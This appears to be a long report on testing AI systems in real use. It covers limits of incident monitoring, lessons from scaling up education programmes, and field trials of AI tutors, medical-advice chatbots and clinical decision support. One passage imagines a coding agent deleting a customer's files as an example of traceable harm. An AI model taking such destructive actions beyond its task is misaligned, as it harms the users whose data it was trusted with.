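Other problems affect all six categories. Monitoring has no trusted standards and costs money, and companies have little incentive to publish what they find. One participant complained that approval for research on people can take months, even when the study is exempt from full ethical review. Such delays count against field trials too, whether before or after release. Many people who monitor systems evidently do not think incident reports are enough, since Rao and colleagues report repeated calls for guidance on field studies as well as on incident monitoring.

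Each incident database has its own criteria, and a workshop participant observed that incidents depend heavily on news coverage. The databases will include a chatbot that leads one user to a spectacular crime but miss one that makes a million pupils slightly worse at algebra. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards that draws on press articles. One entry, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), records the model's launch, although the article behind it reported no harm from the launch. Such entries are useful as warnings, but the number of them reflects news coverage more than actual harm.

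### Why a count of incidents rarely reveals their cause

Suppose that 3% of the users of a companion chatbot have a depressive episode within a year, compared with 2% of all adults. The chatbot may be harmful, or people who are already lonely may be more likely to sign up. Let u be the users' rate, g the rate among all adults, and w the rate that the same users would have had without the chatbot. Then

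u − g = (u − w) + (w − g).

The gap between the rate of episodes among users and the national rate combines the chatbot's effect with the difference between the people who chose it and everyone else. Monitoring gives the company the users' rate, and national statistics give the general rate, but neither shows what the users' rate would have been without the chatbot. Suppose the users' rate is 3%. If it would have been 2% without the chatbot, the chatbot raised it by half. If it would have been 3.5%, the chatbot prevented some episodes, and withdrawing it would do harm. The comparison group in a randomised trial provides an estimate of that missing rate.

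Changes in even a single model's behaviour are hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's period of use than between that model and the next. OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions and made other adjustments during that period, so the researchers could not isolate the cause. The Astra system card gives such confounding as a reason to compare models by replay, which gives both models the same tasks.

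Monitoring can establish a cause when the harm leaves a trace. For example, if a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the log contains the command. Monitoring can also work when a harm is otherwise very rare and soon follows use. Poor exam results, loneliness and most illnesses meet neither condition, because they are common and have many causes.

A gradual release could provide the missing evidence at little extra cost if the company used a lottery to decide who got access first, much as in a stepped-wedge trial, and measured the relevant outcomes both in people with access and in those still waiting. If the company starts with volunteers or its best customers instead, it learns only how the system behaves among people who were keen to have it.

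More data will not settle a dispute over what counts as harm. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes that auditors check continuously whether a system is breaking agreed limits, and state how uncertain they are. It cites the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica accused the tool of bias because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often. The developer replied, using the same data, that a given score meant the same risk for every group. Auditors and trial organisers therefore need to choose their criterion for harm first.

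### Short cycles in place of long trials

The education researchers Alicea and McCormick (2026) raise a more basic objection in *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up*, a Brookings Institution commentary. They argue that a randomised trial presupposes a stable programme that schools apply consistently. But developers of AI tools keep updating the model and rewriting its instructions, and teachers change how they use the tools as they learn. A state that waits years for a result may get one about a version that no longer exists. Meanwhile, nearly two thirds of teachers already use AI in their work, and only one in five educational technology products in classrooms has any evidence that it can improve teaching or learning.

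Alicea and McCormick propose "implementation research and development". Researchers first find out whether teachers can use a tool at all. Then they test single design choices in quick succession, often with A/B tests, and revise the tool after each test. In one study under way, the organisation Teaching Lab is comparing two versions of an AI coach for teachers, one of which puts more emphasis on student-centred teaching. The tool records each exchange, so the researchers can see how teachers respond to the feedback. Alicea and McCormick would pay for a large trial only once the tool is stable and early results look good.

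Asking first whether a tool changes what teachers do is sensible, since a coach that nobody heeds cannot help pupils and a year-long trial would be a costly way to find that out. The danger is that the cycles never end. Each one can make teachers use the tool more readily without ever comparing it with no tool. Alicea and McCormick say outright that their method "is not a substitute for RCTs" (randomised controlled trials). Their real disagreement with advocates of a trial requirement is over what schools may do in the meantime. Alicea and McCormick want leaders to act on strong evidence now instead of waiting for perfect evidence. (Alicea directs a research partnership whose own toolkit the commentary presents as an example of the method.)

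*The Problem with Randomized Controlled Trials in EdTech Research*, from the newsletter On EdTech, is more hostile. It objects that researchers choose a trial for its prestige and only then look for a question to fit it. Many such trials last a few weeks, and pupils may improve for a while simply because a tool is new. The test at the end may also measure learning poorly. Once a company can point to a trial, people stop asking about these problems. The article draws on Coppe and colleagues, who argue that education took the method from medicine although learning is much harder to measure than a temperature or a viral load.

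Most of these objections are to bad trials, and the remedy would be longer and larger ones. Short cycles are even more prone to novelty effects. The objection about prestige is a bigger problem for anyone who wants the law to require trials. If the law didn't specify a trial's length, size and outcome measure, companies would have a strong incentive to run the cheapest one that qualified, and the result would reassure buyers more than it should. On EdTech accepts that trials have a place once researchers have understood the problem, and few advocates of staged trials would disagree.

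### Questions that evidence could settle

The two sides agree that benchmarks are inadequate and that someone should keep monitoring after release. They differ over several matters of fact:

- Do forecasts of a model's misbehaviour also predict its effects on people? Researchers could replay conversations with several models, run field trials of the same models and see whether the rankings agree. If they do, trials add little.
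- When a programme succeeds in a small trial, how often does it succeed after expansion? A low rate would weaken the case for any single trial, though it could strengthen the case for staged ones.
- How often do the things a company can easily record, such as ratings and return visits, move in the opposite direction to learning or health?
- Can monitoring identify a group that is worse off when the average user is not, or does that take a comparison group within each kind of user?
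- Which harms appear only among millions of users or after years, and does withdrawing the system undo them? Gradual release is much safer if most harms are reversible.
- Does a result for one version of an AI tool hold for the next? If effects depend mainly on how a school or clinic uses the tool, a trial may stay informative after the model has changed.
- Do people in a trial come to more harm than they would if the company simply released the product? The answer bears on whether it is the trial or the untested release that needs an ethical defence.

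## What happened when successful education programmes were expanded

Researchers have tested school programmes in randomised trials for decades, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often good results last when programmes are expanded. Von Hippel and Wagner point out in *Does a successful randomized experiment lead to successful policy?* that there are few examples to learn from. Three well-documented ones are smaller classes in the United States, short-term teaching contracts in Kenya, and tutoring. The gains shrank or vanished in all three, for different reasons, although researchers still disagree about what happened in California.

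### Smaller classes in Tennessee, California and Florida

In 1984, Tennessee's legislators were arguing over whether to pay for smaller classes. A review of 77 earlier studies by Glass and Smith suggested that only a deep cut would be worth the money. Glass summarised the results in a formula:

gain in SD = β ln(n_L/n_S),

where n_L and n_S are the numbers of pupils in the large and the small class. In randomised studies that lasted more than a semester, β was 0.45. A cut from 22.5 pupils, the state's average, to 20 would then raise scores by 0.05 SD, and a cut to 15 would raise them by 0.18 SD. Classes of 15 were expensive, so supporters and sceptics compromised on an experiment.

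Project STAR ran from 1985 to 1989 in 79 Tennessee schools. Within each school, researchers randomly assigned kindergarten pupils and teachers to a small class of 13 to 17, a regular class of 22 to 25, or a regular class with a teacher's aide. 99.7% of the children enrolled in the kind of class they were assigned, and the small classes continued to the end of third grade, when children are about nine. The aides made no difference. The small classes raised mathematics and reading scores by 0.15 to 0.20 SD, about what Glass's formula predicted, and by more among poor and Black children. The full gain appeared in the first year. Three quarters of it disappeared after the children returned to regular classes in fourth grade.

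In 1989, the state began Project Challenge, which gave its 17 poorest districts money to cut classes in the same grades to 15 students. The state's education commissioner soon reported that classes had shrunk to that size from between 25 and 28. The official evaluators reported that the districts had climbed in the state's test rankings.

Von Hippel and Wagner later checked the state's report cards for each district and found that they contradicted the earlier account. Spending per pupil rose by about $100 more than in other districts, close to what the grants should have produced. But the targeted grades had 24 pupils for every regular teacher in the second year and 26 in the third, compared with 22 in the rest of the state. Even if every kindergarten teacher taught separate morning and afternoon classes, those ratios would mean classes of about 20. The money could have paid for 216 new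 teachers, enough to lower the ratio to 17 or 18, but the districts apparently did not hire them.

To measure the effect on test scores, von Hippel and Wagner compared districts that were just poor enough to qualify with districts that narrowly missed out. Only one of 12 comparisons favoured Project Challenge, by a statistically insignificant 0.06 SD. With 17 districts, the comparison is imprecise, and the report cards give no teacher numbers from before the programme, so class sizes may have fallen a little. Because the pupils never had small classes, the results are not evidence that small classes fail. Tennessee's next school budget cut the statewide ratio from 26 pupils per regular teacher to 25. By Glass's formula, a cut of that size raises test scores by less than 0.02 SD.

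California cut class sizes on a much larger scale. From 1996 it paid schools $650 for each pupil in a class of 20 or fewer in the early grades, where classes had averaged nearly 30. *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (Jepsen and Rivkin, 2009) reports that the policy cost more than $1 billion a year and created 25,000 teaching posts in its first two years. Schools filled many of the posts with people without a teaching certificate or any experience, while experienced teachers left poor schools for new vacancies in richer areas. Some schools ran out of rooms and put classes in portable buildings.

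Jepsen and Rivkin separated the effect of class size from that of inexperienced teachers by comparing different grades and years within the same schools. Cutting a class by ten pupils raised scores by 0.10 SD in mathematics and 0.06 SD in reading. Having a first-year teacher instead of one with at least two years' experience lowered scores by 0.10 SD in mathematics and 0.07 SD in reading. A pupil who moved from a class of 30 with an experienced teacher to a class of 20 with a first-year teacher therefore gained nothing.

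Von Hippel and Wagner conclude that new and underqualified teachers cancelled the benefit of the policy. Jepsen and Rivkin say only that these teachers "dampened" it, which fits their estimates better. If the share of first-year teachers in a school rises by 20 percentage points, the average loss in mathematics is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 SD, which leaves most of the gain intact. The losses were concentrated in poor schools and in the first few years, after which the share of new teachers returned almost to its old level. These effect sizes are measured against the spread of school averages, which is narrower than the spread of pupils' scores, so a gain of 0.10 SD in California is smaller than a gain of 0.10 SD in Project STAR.

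Another side effect of the policy raised scores. As public schools improved, some families left private ones, and the private share of pupils in the affected grades fell by 1.8 percentage points from an average of 11.7%. In *Education Reform in General Equilibrium* (2018), Gilraine, Macartney and McMillan estimate that smaller classes raised mathematics scores by 0.11 SD directly and that the change in the mix of pupils added 0.16 SD. They put the total after four years in small classes at 0.4 SD. Part of the 0.16 SD reflects who took the public schools' tests rather than extra learning, because the pupils now included children who would have scored well in a private school. Gilraine and colleagues think much of the rest came from the newcomers' influence on their classmates.

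Estimates for California differ so widely partly because the state had no statewide test until the 1997–98 school year, when the policy was already under way. Researchers have had to compare grades and schools that reduced class sizes at different times. Statewide tests from the start and a lottery for the first year's money would have given them a much better comparison.

Florida voters capped class sizes in 2002, at 18 in the early grades, 22 in the middle grades and 25 in high school. The policy cost about $1 billion a year at first and later $3 billion. Von Hippel and Wagner report that scores did not rise and that inexperienced teachers do not appear to be the reason. Class sizes fell by less than in Project STAR, although the cuts in the early grades were nearly as large, and Florida's schools had different pupils and tests, but none of these differences has been shown to explain the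 result.

### The same teaching contract under two employers

Researchers in Kenya tested one cause of failure directly by randomising who ran a contract-teacher programme. Kenyan primary schools were short of teachers, and civil-service teachers were expensive and hard to dismiss. Contract teachers have the same basic training but earn much less and work for a fixed term, with renewal in principle depending on performance. Earlier trials in western Kenya and India had found that contract teachers raised test scores, and in 2009 the Kenyan government announced a national programme.

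*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) describes the pilot. The researchers sorted 192 crowded primary schools from all eight provinces into groups of three similar schools and drew lots within each group. One school received a contract teacher through the education ministry, another received one through the charity World Vision Kenya, and the third received none. The contracts and instructions were identical, and the programme ran for 17 months.

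Pupils in the charity's schools gained an estimated 0.18 SD, compared with 0.02 SD in the government's schools. The government version "had no impact", according to *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. The evidence is less firm than that. In the raw final scores, the two programmes look alike, with gains of 0.15 and 0.12 SD. The difference appears only after adjusting for the schools' scores before the trial, which happened to be higher in the government's group. The adjustment is reasonable, and Bold and colleagues found no sign that anyone had tampered with the random draw. But the adjusted gap of 0.16 SD has a standard error of about 0.10, so the data are compatible with anything from no gap to one of 0.35 SD. A second method, which follows each school over time, gives a gap of 0.20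 SD, just large enough to be statistically significant.

Bold and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the two employers had treated their teachers.

| | Government | Charity | Relation to pupils' progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay in paying salaries | 3.0 months | 2.1 months | Longer delays went with less progress |
| Teachers whose school had a monitoring visit | 85% | 96% | Unclear |
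| Teachers present when researchers came | 63% | 73% | Unclear |
| Teachers who were friends or relatives of school staff or managers | 67% | 37% | None found |
| Teachers who felt that the union represented them | 38% | 15% | Pupils of these teachers made less progress |

The last row concerns the national programme. In October 2010, four months into the pilot, political pressure led the ministry to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide without waiting for the results. The teachers' union sued and later went on strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent. The deal did not cover the teachers in the pilot, but those who worked for the ministry had reason to hope for something similar, and a fixed-term contract is a weak incentive for a teacher who expects a permanent job. The gap between the two programmes was about half as large where government teachers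 had no recorded contact with the union or any of the 18,000. Bold and colleagues call this explanation tentative because the study did not randomly assign contact with the union.

The pilot also included versions with higher pay, central or local hiring, and training for the school's management committee, which includes parents. The best government version combined higher pay, central hiring and a trained committee, and it raised scores by 0.53 SD. Only four schools tried it, so the figure is rough, but it suggests the government could run the programme well. The national programme left out the training. The pilot version most like it had an estimated effect of −0.25 SD, though this also came from four schools and has a wide margin of error. Bold and colleagues have no test scores from the national programme itself.

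### Tutoring, from dozens of pupils to thousands

After the pandemic, American schools spent more than $3 billion of federal aid on tutoring, largely because earlier trials had found big gains. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) pooled 265 randomised trials from 1967 to 2023 and found an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations (SD). The average was 0.55 SD for programmes that offered tutoring to fewer than 100 pupils and 0.32 SD for those that offered it to between 100 and 399.

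The trials most relevant to a large American school district are of American programmes that used standardised tests. Among these, the average effect was 0.21 SD for programmes with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more, and both are still large for education. But only nine of the 265 trials had at least 1,000 tutored pupils, and about three quarters of American public-school pupils are in districts that would need a programme that large.

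Non-randomised evaluations of still bigger programmes found even smaller effects. In eight American districts that together tutored more than 12,000 pupils, the average effects were 0.03 SD in mathematics and 0.07 SD in reading, neither statistically significant. The United Kingdom's national programme raised primary pupils' scores by 0.06 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in English but did not raise older pupils' scores. A statewide programme in Victoria, Australia, had no significant effect.

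Kraft and colleagues consider four explanations. The first is that the way researchers measure and report effects creates part of the apparent decline. Suppose that tutoring raises scores by 0.1 SD and that journals publish only statistically significant gains. A trial with 50 pupils in each group is published only if, by luck, it finds a gain of at least 0.39 SD. A trial with 1,000 in each group needs a gain of only 0.09 SD. Readers would then see large effects in small programmes and small effects in large ones, even though tutoring worked equally well in both.

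The evidence for such selective publication is mixed. Kraft and colleagues found no suspicious cluster of results that were only just statistically significant, and no sign that trials with disappointing results were missing. But the average effect was 0.45 SD in peer-reviewed studies and 0.22 SD in the rest, although the unreviewed studies are also newer, and newer studies tend to find smaller effects. Measuring effects in SDs may also make small programmes look more effective. A small programme can pick pupils with very similar scores, which have a smaller SD, and a gain of two points is 0.4 SD if the SD is five points but 0.2 SD if it is ten.

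A second explanation is that large programmes offer less tutoring. Those with more than 1,000 pupils planned an average of 27 hours per pupil, compared with 39 hours in programmes with 100 to 399, and they were less likely than the smallest programmes to offer one-to-one tutoring. When Kraft and colleagues adjusted for programme design and for features of the studies, such as the type of test, the link between size and effect weakened by about 30%, which leaves most of the decline unexplained.

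Larger programmes also reach different pupils. In the smaller ones, the share of pupils still learning English was 13 percentage points higher, and the share from low-income families was 8 points higher. Some earlier studies found that tutoring helps struggling and low-income pupils most. If the neediest quarter of pupils gain 0.4 SD and everyone else gains 0.1 SD, the average gain will be 0.4 SD in a pilot for the neediest quarter but 0.175 SD in a programme for all pupils, even though no pupil gains less than before.

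The final explanation is poor delivery, which the trials can't confirm because most of them recorded the planned hours instead of the hours pupils received. *Why Hasn't Tutoring Been More Effective?* (Schwartz, 2025) reports better evidence from a large urban district that Stanford University's SCALE Initiative studied. Pupils there received about 30% of the recommended sessions in reading and 36% in mathematics. Tutoring could not begin until November because pupils had to take assessments first. Almost half of the pupils due to have mathematics tutoring never got any, because administrators had not told their teachers. Neither the reading programme nor the mathematics programme raised achievement overall.

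In mathematics, pupils who received at least half of their sessions did make progress. This suggests that the tutoring worked when it took place, although schools that managed to deliver the sessions may also have been better run in other ways. In reading, extra sessions did not help on average, so better delivery alone would not have fixed that programme. Every child started with the same beginners' lessons, and only the weaker readers gained.

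Kraft and colleagues found a smaller decline among programmes that followed a package of common recommendations, including at least three sessions a week, in person and during school hours, with no more than three pupils per tutor. Among these, the average effect was 18% lower in programmes with 100 to 399 pupils than in those with fewer than 100, compared with 42% lower in the full sample. Only one of the largest programmes had the whole package, so the trials can't show whether it limits the decline in programmes with thousands of pupils. *You've Paid for Tutoring. Here's How to Make Sure It Works*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, reports one encouraging result. Among the districts in its study, tutoring had the largest effect in a New Mexico district where pupils received more than 2,000 minutes a year, or about 33 hours.

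### What a bigger trial can reveal

A second trial in ordinary schools, without the original team's help, would have exposed many of these problems. It would have shown whether the first result was luck, whether typical pupils benefit as much as the first volunteers did, and whether busy administrators deliver the programme. For Project Challenge, counting the teachers after one year would have been enough.

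A shortage of good staff is harder to detect. *The Economics of Scale-Up* (Davis, Guryan and colleagues, 2017) uses a real tutoring programme to illustrate what happens when a growing programme needs more of a limited resource, such as skilled tutors. An organisation that needs ten tutors can hire its ten best applicants, but one that needs 100 must also take the next 90. How far quality falls depends on how well the organisation can judge applicants. If interviews reveal little about who will teach well, the first ten tutors will be hardly better than the other 90, and quality will barely fall as the programme grows.

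A small pilot can cheaply test the effect of staffing a programme at scale, even though, as Davis and colleagues observe, running a programme at scale seems to be the only way to find out whether it works at scale. If the full programme would need 100 tutors, researchers can rank the applicants and draw ten at random from the best 100, instead of hiring the top ten. The pilot then has the same mix of tutors as the full programme would have.

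Comparing classes within the same market cannot measure a policy's effects on the whole market. Project STAR needed too few extra teachers to change who was available for hire in Tennessee. Even with 500 schools instead of 79, its small and regular classes would have drawn on the same supply of teachers, so any shortage would have affected both. To measure the effect of the shortage, researchers would have to compare whole regions with and without the policy. In Kenya, the pilot detected the political reaction only because the national programme started while the pilot was running.

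For a staged trial to protect people, the government also has to wait for the results and act on them. Tennessee spent about $7 million a year on Project STAR but then put $2.8 million a year of state money into Project Challenge. Von Hippel and Wagner suspect that the experiment served partly to postpone an expensive decision. Kenya, by contrast, hired 18,000 teachers before it had any results.

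### What carries over to AI

These cases are about people, so the comparison with software is limited. Kraft and colleagues excluded programmes in which a computer taught pupils without a human tutor, so none of their 265 trials tested an AI tutor. A company can give the same model to a million pupils as easily as to a hundred, so the software itself has no equivalent of California's teacher shortage. Other causes of failure do apply to software.

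| What went wrong in schools | Could it happen with an AI tutor? |
|---|---|
| Good staff ran short | Not with the software, but possibly with the people who train teachers to use it |
| The first participants were unusual | Yes; pilots attract keen teachers and confident users |
| Pupils missed their sessions | Yes; the tutor is always available, but pupils may ignore it |
| A weaker programme kept the old name | Yes; the developer may switch to a cheaper model or remove a safeguard |
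| Other people and institutions reacted | Yes; teachers may change their homework, and families may change schools |
| Disappointing trials stayed unpublished | Yes; companies can keep their results private |

Supervision is probably the most important difference between a pilot and ordinary use. Suppose an algebra chatbot raises grades in 20 classes whose teachers read the conversations each week and speak to anyone who has been copying answers. A district then buys it for 2,000 classes, where most teachers have no time to read the conversations, so pupils can copy answers with less risk of being caught. If the pilot's report attributes the gain to the chatbot alone, the district will have no reason to pay for the time teachers need to check the conversations.

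Incentives can also change when a programme expands. The Kenyan contracts were identical, but they seem to have meant different things to teachers depending on who offered them. Likewise, a teacher may confide in an AI coach during a research project and learn from its advice. If the district later uses the coach's records to decide on promotions, the teacher has a reason to tell it only about lessons that went well. The same software then gets worse information and gives worse advice.

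Exact copying also means that a thousand copies of one model may all explain fractions wrongly in the same way until the developer corrects them, whereas human tutors' mistakes vary.

### Lost benefits and injuries

Most of these programmes failed to help pupils, but there is no clear evidence that pupils in Project Challenge, Kenya's government-run schools or the large tutoring programmes learned less than they would have otherwise. The cases are therefore not evidence that a product that is harmless in a trial becomes harmful when millions of people use it.

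Losing a product's benefit can still leave pupils worse off than they were without it if the product also does some harm. A trial measures the net effect. Suppose the algebra chatbot raises grades by 0.3 SD through its explanations and lowers them by 0.1 SD because some pupils copy. The pilot measures a gain of 0.2 SD. If pupils read the explanations only when supervised, the 0.3 SD gain disappears after expansion, the copying continues, and the chatbot now lowers grades by 0.1 SD. An extra hour with a human tutor has few such drawbacks, so a tutoring programme that stops working usually leaves pupils about where they were. A favourable result from a closely supervised pilot is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI system with known drawbacks than for a tutoring programme.

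California's expansion came closest to causing real harm. Some experienced teachers moved to the newly created posts from other grades or from poorer schools. The policy covered only the early grades, so a fifth-grade class that lost its teacher this way stayed the same size. If a beginner took over, the pupils had an inexperienced teacher without the benefit of a smaller class. Jepsen and Rivkin also cite a study which found that the limit of 20 pupils led schools to combine different grades in one class, and that this lowered achievement. Project STAR could not have revealed either problem, because its schools did not have to compete with the rest of the state for teachers and the experiment fixed the size of each class.

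Expansion does not always make harm worse. Low take-up limits harm as well as benefit, because people who don't use a chatbot can't get bad advice from it. The choice of participants can also bias a trial's estimate of harm in either direction. Researchers who recruit mostly people in distress to test a companion chatbot may find more harm per user than the general public would suffer, but they may find less if they exclude anyone with a history of mental illness, as a cautious ethics board might insist.

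## What trials found when people used AI in classrooms, clinics and daily life

Short experiments rarely show how many people will ignore an AI system, because participants have agreed to use it. In ordinary schools and clinics, people have often used AI less than its developers hoped, or have not followed its advice. This has made the benefits smaller than earlier tests suggested, and a field trial of political persuasion found that a feared harm was also smaller.

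### AI tutors at Harvard and in Tennessee

Gregory Kestin and colleagues gave Harvard undergraduates two physics lessons in random order, one in a class where students worked actively on problems and one with an AI tutor designed for the course. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report in *One Click Away* that the tutor roughly doubled students' gains on a test straight afterwards. According to the blog Live in the Future, the trial had 194 students and the tutor's advantage was 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations (SD). The average effect of human tutoring was 0.42 SD in the trials that Kraft and colleagues pooled.

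The Harvard experiment was closer to a laboratory study than a field trial. It covered a single lesson with the tutor and tested students on what they had just learned.

Oreopoulos and Low ran a field trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that the nonprofit Khan Academy launched in 2023. The trial lasted two school years, from 2024 to 2026, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school. In those grades, pupils who were behind in mathematics used their existing daily remedial sessions to practise on Khan Academy's website, with Khanmigo one click away. The other grades kept their usual remedial sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools also included practice software, but without an AI tutor. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions instead of supplying answers, a restriction that avoided harm to learning in a Turkish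 school trial of a similar tutor.

The programme raised scores on a standardised mathematics test by about 0.06 SD per school year, though the evidence for this two-year average is borderline (p < 0.10). The estimate was 0.02 SD in the first year, which chance could easily explain, and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more. Oreopoulos and Low had also registered the state's own mathematics test as a main outcome, but those results are not yet complete.

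Records of pupils' messages in the second year show how little they used the tutor:

- 96% of pupils sent Khanmigo at least one message.
- The median pupil wrote to it on a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.
- 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and another 24% were clicks on suggested prompts.
- 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.
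- 9% had nothing to do with the exercise, such as requests for jokes or raps.

In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself, but pupils did not write noticeably more often.

The AI tutor may have contributed nothing to the gain. Each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD. An earlier study of the same website without Khanmigo found 0.005 SD on average and 0.009 SD in the most efficient classrooms. Within the Khanmigo grades, pupils who mastered more skills each week made more progress, but those who chatted more did not once the researchers adjusted for skills mastered. That adjustment may understate the tutor's effect, because its help could be the reason some pupils mastered a skill. A third group with Khan Academy but no Khanmigo would have shown whether the tutor contributed to the gain.

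In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers to "anchor on" 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full year of participation. The trial's smaller averages include pupils who had left the remedial sessions, many because their scores had improved. The 0.14 figure is reasonable for a pupil who stays all year, but it is an overestimate if pupils who left kept some of the benefit. It also measures the effect of the whole programme, of which the AI tutor was one part.

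A prediction based on the Harvard result would have overestimated the gain in Tennessee by a factor of nine or more. Low use explains only part of the gap. Scores on a quiz about one lesson are much easier to raise than scores on a standardised test of a year's mathematics, and Harvard undergraduates differ from 12-year-olds who are behind in the subject. A better test before release would have involved struggling pupils and a broader exam, but it would still have overestimated the gain if an adult had sat beside each pupil to make sure they used the tutor.

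### The five-percent problem

Tennessee's pupils had a fixed time for practice, but where use is optional, only about 5% of pupils use a typical education program as its maker recommends. Laurence Holt named this the "five-percent problem" in 2024. Developers often report results for these pupils alone. If a program raises their scores by 0.3 SD and does nothing for anyone else, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.015 SD.

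Setting aside time for an AI tool does not always get children to use it. In a Stanford study published in June 2026, two districts expected young children to use an AI literacy tutor for two 30-minute sessions a week. According to LA School Report, the children averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. Adding human tutors to encourage the children increased use but not achievement. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), the researcher Carly Robinson said "we never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out" whether the tutor works.

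Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor, did better. About 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in 2025–26. The tutor could speak through a cartoon version of the pupil's own teacher, and it understood Spanish and six other languages. Teachers chose the problems. The half of pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all.

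The study took place in real classrooms but was not a randomised trial, and Barshay points out that the pupils who used Goblins more may simply have been more motivated. The claim that Goblins overcame the five-percent problem also depends on how much use counts as enough. Only 6% of pupils used it for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation for education software. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, hopes to pay for a randomised trial.

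More use does not necessarily mean more learning. Gallegos (2026, *Guidance Over Adoption*) ran two randomised field trials with about 300 econometrics students at a Chilean university, all of whom had access to a chatbot based on their course materials. Before the midterm exam, a random third received messages encouraging them to use it. The messages raised the share who said they had used it by 11 percentage points but did not improve exam results. Before the final exam, Gallegos randomised the students again and sent about half of them three emails on how to use the chatbot as a tutor, for instance by asking it for practice questions and checking its answers. These students scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than the rest and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass.

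Both trials used the same chatbot, so testing the chatbot alone could not have predicted the difference. The gain came entirely from questions that required a written answer, which is consistent with students having practised reasoning. But each group had fewer than 150 students, all on one course, and the estimate is imprecise. The Chilean result also suggests that getting pupils to use AI is not the main problem, and that a school that only increases log-ins may gain nothing.

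Some trials in ordinary schools have found larger benefits. Oreopoulos and Low cite an evaluation in 11 Ghanaian schools, where pupils who used Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, twice a week gained about 0.36 SD. Such studies are still rare. Stanford SCALE's review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, published in November 2026, counted 52 papers on generative AI in education whose methods could establish cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Five of the 32 new papers studied tools for pupils in American schools, while the March review had no such papers. The reviewers warn against applying the findings to American schools in general.

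### When the public asks a chatbot for medical advice

A patient who consults a chatbot has to decide what to tell it and whether to believe the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), studied both decisions with 1,298 British adults. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined they were the patient, named conditions that might be responsible, and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge.

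The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a simulation in which another AI model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| An AI "patient" with help from a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with help from a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

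People who used a chatbot chose the right action about as often as people who used their usual methods. But the chatbots made people worse at naming a relevant condition than those using their usual methods, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with about 95% when the model had the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. Participants also often failed to pick the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant one. The rate of identifying a relevant condition therefore fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario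 and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the model told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Scores on ordinary benchmarks were a poor guide to how well users would do. Bean and colleagues selected 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored more than 80% on them while its users scored below 20% in the experiment. The simulated patients came closer to the human average, but their results did not show which scenarios people would find hard, and their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to that of real participants.

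This was a laboratory study with human users, who were paid £2.25 to imagine being ill. Someone with a real headache may ask more questions than they did, or may be too frightened to think clearly. The models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues want developers to test models with users before offering them to patients, and to move to more realistic conditions once a model succeeds in scenarios. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, compared such tests to clinical trials of new medicines in a statement from the University of Oxford (2026). The study supports testing with human users more strongly than it supports field trials, because it found the problem without any patients.

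### Nurses and clinicians with AI support

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, a 2025 article in AI Frontiers, describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with data highlighted by AI, or with both the prediction and the highlighting.

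Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to the gap between participants' ratings of emergencies and of other cases without AI, so a drop of about 100% is enough to make an emergency look like a routine case. Without AI, nurses easily handled some of the cases the algorithm got wrong.

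Participants did not reliably notice when a prediction was wrong, although separate tests of the nurses and the algorithm had suggested that the two would work well together because each was strong where the other was weak. An average score could easily have hidden this danger. If every case were one of these two extremes, a 60% gain or a 108% loss, AI would improve the average as long as fewer than 36% of its predictions were misleading.

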